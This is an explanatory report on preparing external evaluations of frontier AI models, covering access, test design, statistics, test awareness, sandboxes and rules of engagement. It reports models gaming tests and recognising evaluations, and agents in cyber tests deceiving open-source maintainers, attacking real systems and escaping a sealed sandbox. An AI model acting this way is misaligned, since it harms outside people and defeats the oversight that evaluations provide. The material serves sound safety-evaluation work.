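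The ratings are expert judgments, which the authors describe as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real-world examples have little to do with evaluation. The closest is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which appeared in full on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers in 2023. The leak is a strong argument against sending evaluators the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them run approved operations on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

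The usual way to address the fear that a model's weights will be stolen is to give evaluators access through an interface. A suitable interface lets them request log-probabilities, fine-tune the model or read selected activations without receiving the weights. The developer can limit each request to what the evaluation needs. Such an interface takes time to build, so a developer that starts in the week of an evaluation will probably be able to offer only ordinary queries. The interface also doesn't prevent an evaluator from misusing a helpful-only model or training a copy on its answers. Those risks require vetting, monitoring and contracts.

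Evaluators can work with the most sensitive material at the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries that use document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening. On-site work suits training records and internal reports, which evaluators can read without taking a copy. Its main drawbacks are travel and staff time, and the developer may not let evaluators bring their own tools.

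A secure enclave is a computing environment that isolates the data and code inside it from the rest of the machine. In principle, an evaluator could run a private test on a private model inside one, and only the agreed results would come out. This would protect both the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights. However, privacy-preserving tools still handle very large computations poorly, according to Charnock and colleagues, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

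CAISI is working on this problem with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for secure computation between organisations. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement to develop evaluation methods for cases where the data, model or benchmark must remain confidential. According to ExecutiveGov, they will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying it. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not commit any developer to accept the method for a frontier model, so evaluators planning for the next release should not rely on it yet.

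These answers make a good case for AL2 through an interface and for selected white-box tools. The case for unrestricted white-box access is weaker, because the harm from a leak could be permanent and the benefit for closed models is largely untested.

### An access procedure prepared in advance

Even extensive access can fail for mundane reasons, such as an expired password or a limit of ten requests a minute. An access procedure is a written plan for how the evaluator will get into the system, what it can do there and how its access will end.

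Evaluators first need accounts. The developer checks the evaluator's security and approves named people, who then set up multifactor logins or hardware keys. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an evaluator's security before it receives access, and screening its staff. Either could easily take longer than the evaluation window. The plan should include at least one backup person, since nobody can use a single engineer's account when that engineer is ill.

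The evaluator next calculates the rate limits that its planned runs require. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used 170 tasks, with a budget of up to 32 million tokens for each attempt. One attempt at every task could therefore use up to 5.4 billion tokens. To finish in five days of continuous running, METR would have needed a limit of about 760,000 tokens a minute. METR found that the model gained only modestly from going beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, and a budget of that size would lower the requirement to about 120,000 a minute. An evaluator that does this calculation a month ahead can request a higher limit or plan fewer runs. It also needs to check the limit on reasoning traces, which may be lower than the limit on answers.

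Logging is harder to agree on. The developer wants records of who used the model and for what, especially if the model has reduced safeguards, because OpenAI has reported incidents in which such configurations reached the public internet during tests. But a full record would also contain the evaluator's private questions. One compromise is for the developer to routinely log the user, time and volume of each session, and to look at the content only if an agreed alarm goes off. The developer's automatic abuse detection also needs to recognise the evaluator's accounts, because a biosecurity test involves thousands of questions about pathogens that the system should block from anyone else.

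The data-handling rules should specify where the evaluator stores transcripts, who may read them and when the evaluator must delete them. Hurel and colleagues suggest a ban on logging data in a way that would help someone copy the model. The ban should still allow evaluators to keep full transcripts, which they need to look for cheating and to defend their findings. A reasonable deletion date would be some months after publication, when any dispute is likely to be over. Outputs from a helpful-only model may be dangerous and need more secure storage.

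Both sides then try the whole procedure on an older model. The evaluator logs in, runs a few tasks at the planned rate, and confirms that the traces arrive complete and the filters are off. The rehearsal should use the same interface as the new model, because small differences can matter. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an interface that lacked a setting for generating several responses at once, so METR's harness used more tokens per action, and METR raised the budget to the highest it had ever used. A rehearsal can't catch a fault that appears only with the new model, but it narrows down the possible causes.

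Finally, the procedure sets an end date, on which the credentials expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues also recommend a termination checklist and a search for dormant accounts, since an attacker could exploit any left open. An evaluator may still have experiments to finish or a disputed result to repeat after the model's release day, so the procedure should name someone at the developer who can extend the date. It should also say how long the developer will keep the tested checkpoint available.

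## Test methods built before the model arrives

An evaluator with access to a new model can learn little from its answers without a method for turning them into a finding. The method includes the tasks, the harness, the scoring rules and something to compare the scores with. It is ready once the evaluator has run it on an earlier model, from the first task to the final result.

### What a ready method contains

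UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published checks for a new test to pass before joining its suite for autonomous behaviour. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires some of these checks and recommends others. The table combines them with METR's practice in its time-horizon work.

| Part | How evaluators make it | How they check it beforehand |
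|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ask an expert how they would do the job, then build a self-contained version | Run them on a current model and read the logs for broken tools and connection errors |
| Proof that tasks are solvable | A person or a model completes at least one example in each category | Keep the log of the successful attempt |
| Human baseline | Pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks | Record who they were and what help they had |
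| Harness | Start from a standard agent and customise it if that materially improves performance | Write automatic tests for every custom tool |
| Scoring | Automatic pass or fail, with extra measures of partial progress | Write automatic tests for the scorer |
| Transcript review | List the signs of cheating and breakdown, and decide how to rescore them | Try the list on transcripts from older models |
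| Earlier results | Run older models on the same tasks with the same budget | Rerun them when the set-up changes |

Expert advice matters because professionals often have tools that make a task much easier. A test-writer who has never heard of these tools may build a test that an agent fails only because it lacks something any real attacker would have. Black and colleagues also want each test to measure a single ability. If a model solves a problem but loses the point for formatting its answer wrongly, the score understates what it can do.

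The proof of solvability catches tasks that are impossible by accident. OpenAI considers faults such as missing files, unreliable services and scoring rules that depend on unstated details common enough to treat as a standard risk. A model's failure on a broken task looks just like a lack of ability. One successful example per category is a modest requirement, since the other examples may still be broken. It is still harder to meet than it sounds, because UK AISI wants tests that models will not master for 12 to 24 months, and a person has to complete the task if no current model can.

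People also supply the human baseline, without which a score is hard to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes hiring professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It thinks these times are probably longer than an employee would need, because the professionals lack an employee's background knowledge of the work, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours.

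*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Evaluators who follow it should report the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Evaluators without a baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. Recruiting virologists for a baseline could take months, but it doesn't depend on the new model.

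The best harness depends at least partly on the model. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 89 command-line tasks, the model scored 57.5% in a general-purpose harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, an experimental harness more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance. An evaluator can't know in advance which harness will suit a new model, so METR first tries several on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the chosen one on a larger, separate set. OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least one baseline run in Codex. Evaluators can get all the candidate harnesses working beforehand and leave only the choice between them for the evaluation window.

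Preparation can only shorten an evaluation so much, even for an experienced team. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, which in theory should take a day. But the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious runs, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 would have been too short for this method, however well the institute had prepared.

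Haste can also weaken the tests. Anthropic says that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. It also acknowledged that hurried staff may accept code they don't fully understand. An evaluator that finishes its infrastructure a month early can have people or an older model debug it.

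### How much the set-up changes the number

The token budget is one of the most important settings in a test of an agent. UK AISI found a 59% gain on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, after increasing the budget tenfold. This was the largest gain it measured, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical model would improve.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, shows how a small token budget can hide an ability. Its attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt could have run a thousand attempts and correctly reported that no model took over the network.

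The same article estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on the institute's narrower cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reached the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and the upward trend in task length over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small fixed budget therefore underestimates both a new model's ability and its improvement over its predecessor.

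More tokens don't always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five public benchmarks, with much larger token budgets than usual and ten runs per task.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
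| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens didn't help, at least with this harness, since every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

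The models could also submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 when it was told whether each answer was right. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A criminal breaking into a network can see whether the attack worked, but someone asking for an untested laboratory procedure can't, so a biology test that includes this feedback may overstate the danger.

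An evaluator can work out the score at every token budget from one set of long runs. McFadyen and colleagues did this by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues describe the remaining growth as weak when performance improves by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. METR (2026) argues that a score at a fixed cost is unsatisfactory when returns have not levelled off, and that reporting how much each further increase improves the score may be more useful. UK AISI is trying to establish "minimum informative budgets", below which evaluators can learn little from a failure. An evaluator could estimate this minimum on the previous model, then allow extra for the new one.

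Reviewing transcripts can change a result as much as changing the budget does. According to OpenAI's playbook, when METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of them came from exploiting the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. METR added the model to its time-horizon page on 10 April 2026. UK AISI reports that METR's results imply time horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the correction equals nearly five months of progress.

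To find cheating, METR first uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs. Several people then check the flagged runs and agree on any new scores. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which is sensible but can understate the ability of a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts instead would have left METR with no data on GPT-5.6 Sol for several of the most informative long tasks.

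Evaluators can reduce cheating by closing the loopholes that older models find. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, and evaluators can compare wordings long before a new model arrives.

### How many runs to plan for

Two runs of the same model on the same task can end differently, so a success rate is an estimate with a margin of error. If a model succeeds in a proportion *p* of *n* independent runs, the 95% margin is approximately 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. At a success rate of 30%, for example, the margin is about 13 percentage points with 50 runs and about 6 with 200.

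If a rare behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a model sabotages its work in one of every 100 runs on average, an evaluator that makes 50 runs has about a 39% chance of catching it. With 300 runs, the chance is about 95%. An evaluator needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance, so a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs requires about 3,000.

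The cost in the table is based on an average of about $10 per run, which UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports for tests limited to 50 million tokens.

| Runs | Margin at a 30% success rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 behaviour | Cost at $10 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points | 39% | $500 |
| 100 | ±9 points | 63% | $1,000 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 87% | $2,000 |
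| 300 | ±5 points | 95% | $3,000 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | more than 99.9% | $10,000 |

These sums are small for one task, but a suite of 100 tasks with 300 runs each would cost $300,000. Speed may be a tighter limit than cost. If each of 300 runs used the full 50 million tokens, finishing them in three days would require a rate limit of about 3.5 million tokens a minute.

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them for longer runs or for more runs, and should choose based on the claim being tested. A few very long runs are the best way to find out whether a model can complete a 20-hour attack. Testing a claim that a model rarely falsifies data takes thousands of runs, which can be short. If every test gets 50 runs of 10 million tokens each, the token limit may be too low for the attack test, and there may be too few runs for the falsification test.

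All of this arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, but they usually aren't if the evaluator repeats the same tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 such tasks six times each, and the model succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. The 300 runs give about as much information about the model's success rate on this kind of task as 69 independent runs would. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, twice the figure from the simple formula.

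Narrowing the margins of error takes more tasks, and these need to be ready early because an evaluator can't write and check 50 new ones in a week, although it can add extra runs on the last afternoon. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual reference for the statistics, including how to adjust for related results. Software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates the margins from the table of scores that a harness already produces. When its developers reanalysed a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

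### The method Apollo lacked for Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. miclchen notes that Apollo had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said it thought it was being tested, so more runs would not have helped.

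Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and that these would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a statement it wrote with Anthropic for the system card, Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The missing method would still have given informative results when the model suspected a test. The system card does not describe the experiments Apollo had in mind, but two approaches are obvious. An evaluator can build scenarios that the model finds hard to tell from real work. Or it can change how strongly the model suspects a test and measure whether the model's behaviour changes, as Apollo and OpenAI did by editing o3's reasoning. Both take time to design, and the evaluator then has to check that it has changed only the model's suspicion.

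A higher rate limit would have produced more transcripts in which Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Access to the model's activations would have been more useful, and Apollo Research has since argued for such access. Even with it, Apollo would have had to find the internal signals of test awareness, learn to suppress them and check for side effects.

Anthropic had those tools. After suppressing the signals in Opus 4.6, it concluded that a much less aware version would behave slightly worse than the original but still substantially better than Claude Opus 4.1. An outside evaluator could have checked this conclusion only with both the access and a working method.

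A longer window would have given Apollo more time to develop the experiments, but much of that work did not need Opus 4.6. Apollo had already reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests, so researchers could have developed methods on that model and its successors. Some of the work would still have had to wait for Opus 4.6, because a scenario that seems real to one model may not seem real to the next.

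With a prepared method and results from earlier models, evaluators can evidently make a detailed comparison in three working days. UK AISI tested Opus 4.6 in that time, using simulated research tasks of the kind that Souly and colleagues later described, and compared the results with those from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the older models, and refused to help with safety research in 26%, compared with about 60% for the other two.

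It is much less clear that UK AISI had solved Apollo's problem. When the institute showed Opus 4.6 one simulated and one real conversation and asked which was the evaluation, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, yet it mentioned tests less often. The institute warned that this complicated its results, and that the model might sabotage research only very rarely or only when confident it would not be noticed.

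Apollo and UK AISI faced a similar doubt, and one withheld its assessment while the other published with a warning. Readers learned more from the published assessment, although some will remember "no sabotage" and forget the warning. METR (2026) later raised the same doubt in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment tests were, both because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour.

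### How prepared tests wear out

A test that works well on one model can be nearly useless a year later, partly because models get better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

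The study measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted. It also assumes that the models answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internals of six models and found that all six represented test prompts and real prompts differently.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. UK AISI (2026) reports that during one of its cyber tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people after wrongly concluding that they were part of the simulation.

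Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how recognisable a test is alongside its result. Their software works with any test built in Inspect, the framework that UK AISI requires for its own suite, so an evaluator could rank its scenarios on current models and rewrite the most recognisable ones. The evaluator has to repeat the measurement when the new model arrives, because that model may recognise scenarios as tests when its predecessors did not. The measurement compares tests with transcripts of real use, which models judge differently depending on which model wrote them. An unreleased model has no public transcripts, so the evaluator has to use other models' transcripts and correct for the difference.

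Tests also become too easy. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of security challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each task. Anthropic said its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the institute's other range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

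A test that models always pass can show that a danger exists, but it can't rule one out or show how much more dangerous the next model is. METR reached this point in May 2026, when it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

UK AISI's aim of 12 to 24 months looks ambitious at the current pace. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, they grow about sevenfold in a year and fiftyfold in two. GPT-5.4's time horizon is 6 hours, so a suite would need tasks of about 43 hours to challenge the best models a year later, and about 315 hours, or eight working weeks, to challenge them two years later. Three people completing a single 43-hour task for a human baseline would need about 130 hours in total. Evaluators may have to rely more on expert estimates of how long tasks take, as METR already does for some of its tasks, and accept less certainty.

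A test suite stays useful for longer if its difficulty can be adjusted. Black and colleagues favour tests with a range of difficulty levels, and recommend dividing long tasks into parts that evaluators can score separately. Because The Last Ones has 32 steps, UK AISI could see models improving before any of them completed it. Evaluators can also make an existing network harder to attack by adding defences, which costs less than building a new one.

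Finally, the tasks or their answers can leak into training data. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition, and Anthropic was concerned that the model had seen material from the competition during training. UK AISI requires the documentation of every test to include a "canary string", a unique series of characters that helps it detect whether the files have entered a training set. Developers can also use the string to filter the files out of their training data. Neither method works if someone copies the questions without the string.

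An agent with internet access can find leaked answers during a test. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its checks on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and found 11 more problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved 8 of them. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, so leaks are not always serious, but Anthropic had to rerun the problems to find that out.

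Private tasks leak more slowly than public ones, and evaluators can replace a few at a time. If they replace all the tasks at once, they can't compare new scores with old ones unless they run at least one model on both versions. The weeks after a model release are a good time to do this because the newest model is public. Evaluators can use it to find loopholes in the new tasks, and its scores will be the comparison for the next model.

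## The test environment and the rules for agents in it

An agent can do more damage during a test than a model that only answers questions, because it runs commands that change whatever machine they reach. Evaluators therefore put agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment which also contains the systems they are meant to attack. If the sandbox has a gap, an agent may attack a real company.

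Cyber tests are unusually likely to expose gaps in the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests push agents to persist and work around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The runs are also long. In the ones where Claude models broke into real systems, the agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic, so nobody could have watched every step. Evaluators usually run these tests with the developer's filters off, so the environment may be the only safeguard against a real attack.

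Faults in the environment can also distort the score. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Even so, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The institute calls its results a floor on what the models can do, but this fault tends to inflate them because it made the network easier to attack than intended.

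### What the rules of engagement cover

Security teams already write rules of engagement for penetration tests, in which a company pays people to attack its own network. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the usual contents: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, and a duty to tell the client if the tester comes across live data.

For AI agents, the table below draws mainly on what Anthropic asks of outside testers and on ten voluntary American practices published on 16 October 2026. CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote the practices. *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, from The Vanguard USA, summarises them.

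| Subject | What the rule settles | How to make it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted systems | Which machines the agent may attack, and which it must leave alone | Make everything else unreachable |
| Internet access | Whether the agent has any, and what for | Block it by default, or allow only approved addresses through a monitored gateway |
| Credentials | Which passwords and keys the agent gets, and whether it may use others it finds | Keep the keys to the model's own interface outside the sandbox |
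| Monitoring | Who or what watches the run | Give the monitor the scope of the exercise and the power to block actions |
| Stop conditions | What ends a run, including a failure of the monitor | Shut down automatically, and give the agent a way to stop |
| Notification | Whom to call at the evaluator, the developer and any affected organisation | Agree on named contacts in advance |

The evaluator has to put the same rules into its agreement with the developer, the agent's prompt and the network settings. If these differ, an agent can follow its prompt and still do something that both organisations meant to forbid.

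Stop conditions need to be rehearsed, just as the harness does. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that the agent has lost access to every system. The drill should include several agents working together, since agents that behave well alone may behave badly as a group. An agent also needs a way to abort its task. In a January 2026 test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to do so.

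### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice.

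In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project by deceiving its maintainers. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant.

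This happened in ten of the 122 runs (8%), but nine of those were with Mythos 5, making up 21% of that model's runs. Neither figure is a good guide to how often this would happen again, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

UK AISI had some of the rules in the table but not others. Its prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. As OpenAI explains, UK AISI meant the simulated range to be the boundary but never told the agents how they could use the internet. It judged Sol's two actions unsanctioned by sensible criteria that nobody had given the agents: the actions involved real accounts and services outside the range, and the task did not require them.

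The other gap was in monitoring. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The institute concedes that monitoring designed for this test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

UK AISI's explanation starts with the agents' persistence. They were trying to solve the task, and deceiving people was one way they found to do it. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the intended scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards misbehaviour, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute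 also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

UK AISI also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The evaluation started four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a sealed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a failure of preparation, because the institute could have written the missing instruction, checked the prompts and set up the monitor before any of the seven models ran.

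The institute cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It also notes that the agents did not escape the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, and that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested. In August it was unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It later reported that Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the simulation. On 23 October UK AISI published a separate analysis of the model's alignment failures.

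### A wrong rule and a rule that nobody enforced

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, rightly required its agents to work without the internet, and the prompts told them that they had no access. But a misconfiguration left the connection open, and in one scenario the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Some models attacked the real site and reached its production database.

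Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says the company normally checks invented names against real companies and websites but missed this one because the domain was obscure. The prompt gave the internal addresses where the model should look for its target, and most runs stayed there. The fault affected several customers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed it separately. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in an incident database, also names Meta.

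It is not entirely clear what kind of mistake this was. Anthropic calls it both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, and Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing on each challenge's set-up. If one side thought internet access was off and the other knew it was on, a written list of settings that both had to approve would have exposed the disagreement. If neither knew it was on, only a test of the connection would have helped.

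A connection test would not have revealed the problem in UK AISI's case, because the network worked as staff had configured it. Someone needed to consider beforehand what a capable agent might do with its access. The problem was different again in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, where the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an environment that was meant to be sealed.

| Case | Rule on internet use | What the environment did | What might have caught it beforehand |
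|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Access allowed, with no stated limits | Worked as configured | A review of the rule |
| Irregular | No access | Left a connection open | A connection test before each run |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No access | Failed under attack | An attack on the sandbox itself |

An evaluator that has done one of these checks may still be exposed to the other two failures. Rehearsing with an older model is a weak substitute for any of the checks. Irregular reports that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. At that rate, a 500-run rehearsal would have had at most a 5% chance of producing one (1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.05). An evaluator that tried to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would have found the open connection in seconds.

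The cases also suggest wording the agent's rules as instructions rather than factual claims. Irregular's agents were told that they had no internet access, which was false. A model that believes this claim has reason to think that anything it can reach is part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake.

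### How far a written rule can be trusted

In UK AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra, clearer limits on internet use nearly eliminated attacks on outside projects, which is good evidence that explicit instructions matter. Anthropic found something similar when it reran parts of an incident with Claude Opus 4.7. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

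Mythos 5 was harder to deter. In one of Irregular's scenarios, it uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence the model saw to make it clearer that the internet was real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

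These experiments changed Anthropic's view of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, largely because the models said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, which is still too often to justify leaving a connection open.

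The evaluator should write the instruction but build the network as if the agent will ignore it. An instruction takes little effort to write and probably prevents most violations, but even with the clearer instructions, Astra made 2 attacks in 500 runs. At that rate, there would be about 40 attacks in 10,000 runs.

### Looking back through 141,006 runs

Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching old transcripts. It started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents across six runs. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

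The notification rule should require a warning to everyone testing the same model. Anthropic had identified all three incidents, one of them involving Mythos 5, by 24 July. UK AISI started testing Mythos 5 with open internet access the next day. Anthropic was still working out what had happened, and one day is very little notice, but such a rule would have applied.

The search also missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. These runs included the January incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

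Much of this work went into finding out which runs had an internet connection. The SC Media commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", an idea borrowed from how companies track changes to their software. The receipt would record which version ran, with which configuration, who approved it and what had changed. An evaluator that discovered a fault months later could then tell each developer whether its tests were affected.

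The record needs to include both the intended settings and a measurement of the actual conditions, such as the result of a connection test at the start of each run. The intended settings alone would not have been enough for Irregular's scenario, where they would have included "no internet access".

Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened. By then, an evaluator that deletes all its data soon after publishing a report would have had nothing left to search. If confidentiality requires deleting transcripts early, it would make sense to keep network logs and configuration records longer, because they contain fewer of either side's secrets.

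### What evaluators and developers changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most evaluation activity, after completing what UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls the first phase of its security work. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had made three changes:

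- tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation
- monitoring that watches a run as it happens and can flag or block actions
- a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments, with added checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route

The pause lasted about two months, during which OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models. UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra in that time, but it could not use some of its most demanding tests.

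Anthropic also paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and had resumed them by 31 August under new conditions. Any organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to letting the sandbox connect only to the model's own interface by default, and to verifying this before every evaluation. It must also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape from it, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If a run goes outside its scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise.

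Evaluators therefore need a secure environment before they can get access. An organisation without one can't use a few days of the evaluation window to build it, because it won't receive the reduced-safeguard model until it has committed to these practices. The requirement is reasonable, but a government institute can meet it more easily than a small nonprofit can, and developers will need to ensure that it doesn't reduce the number of independent testers.

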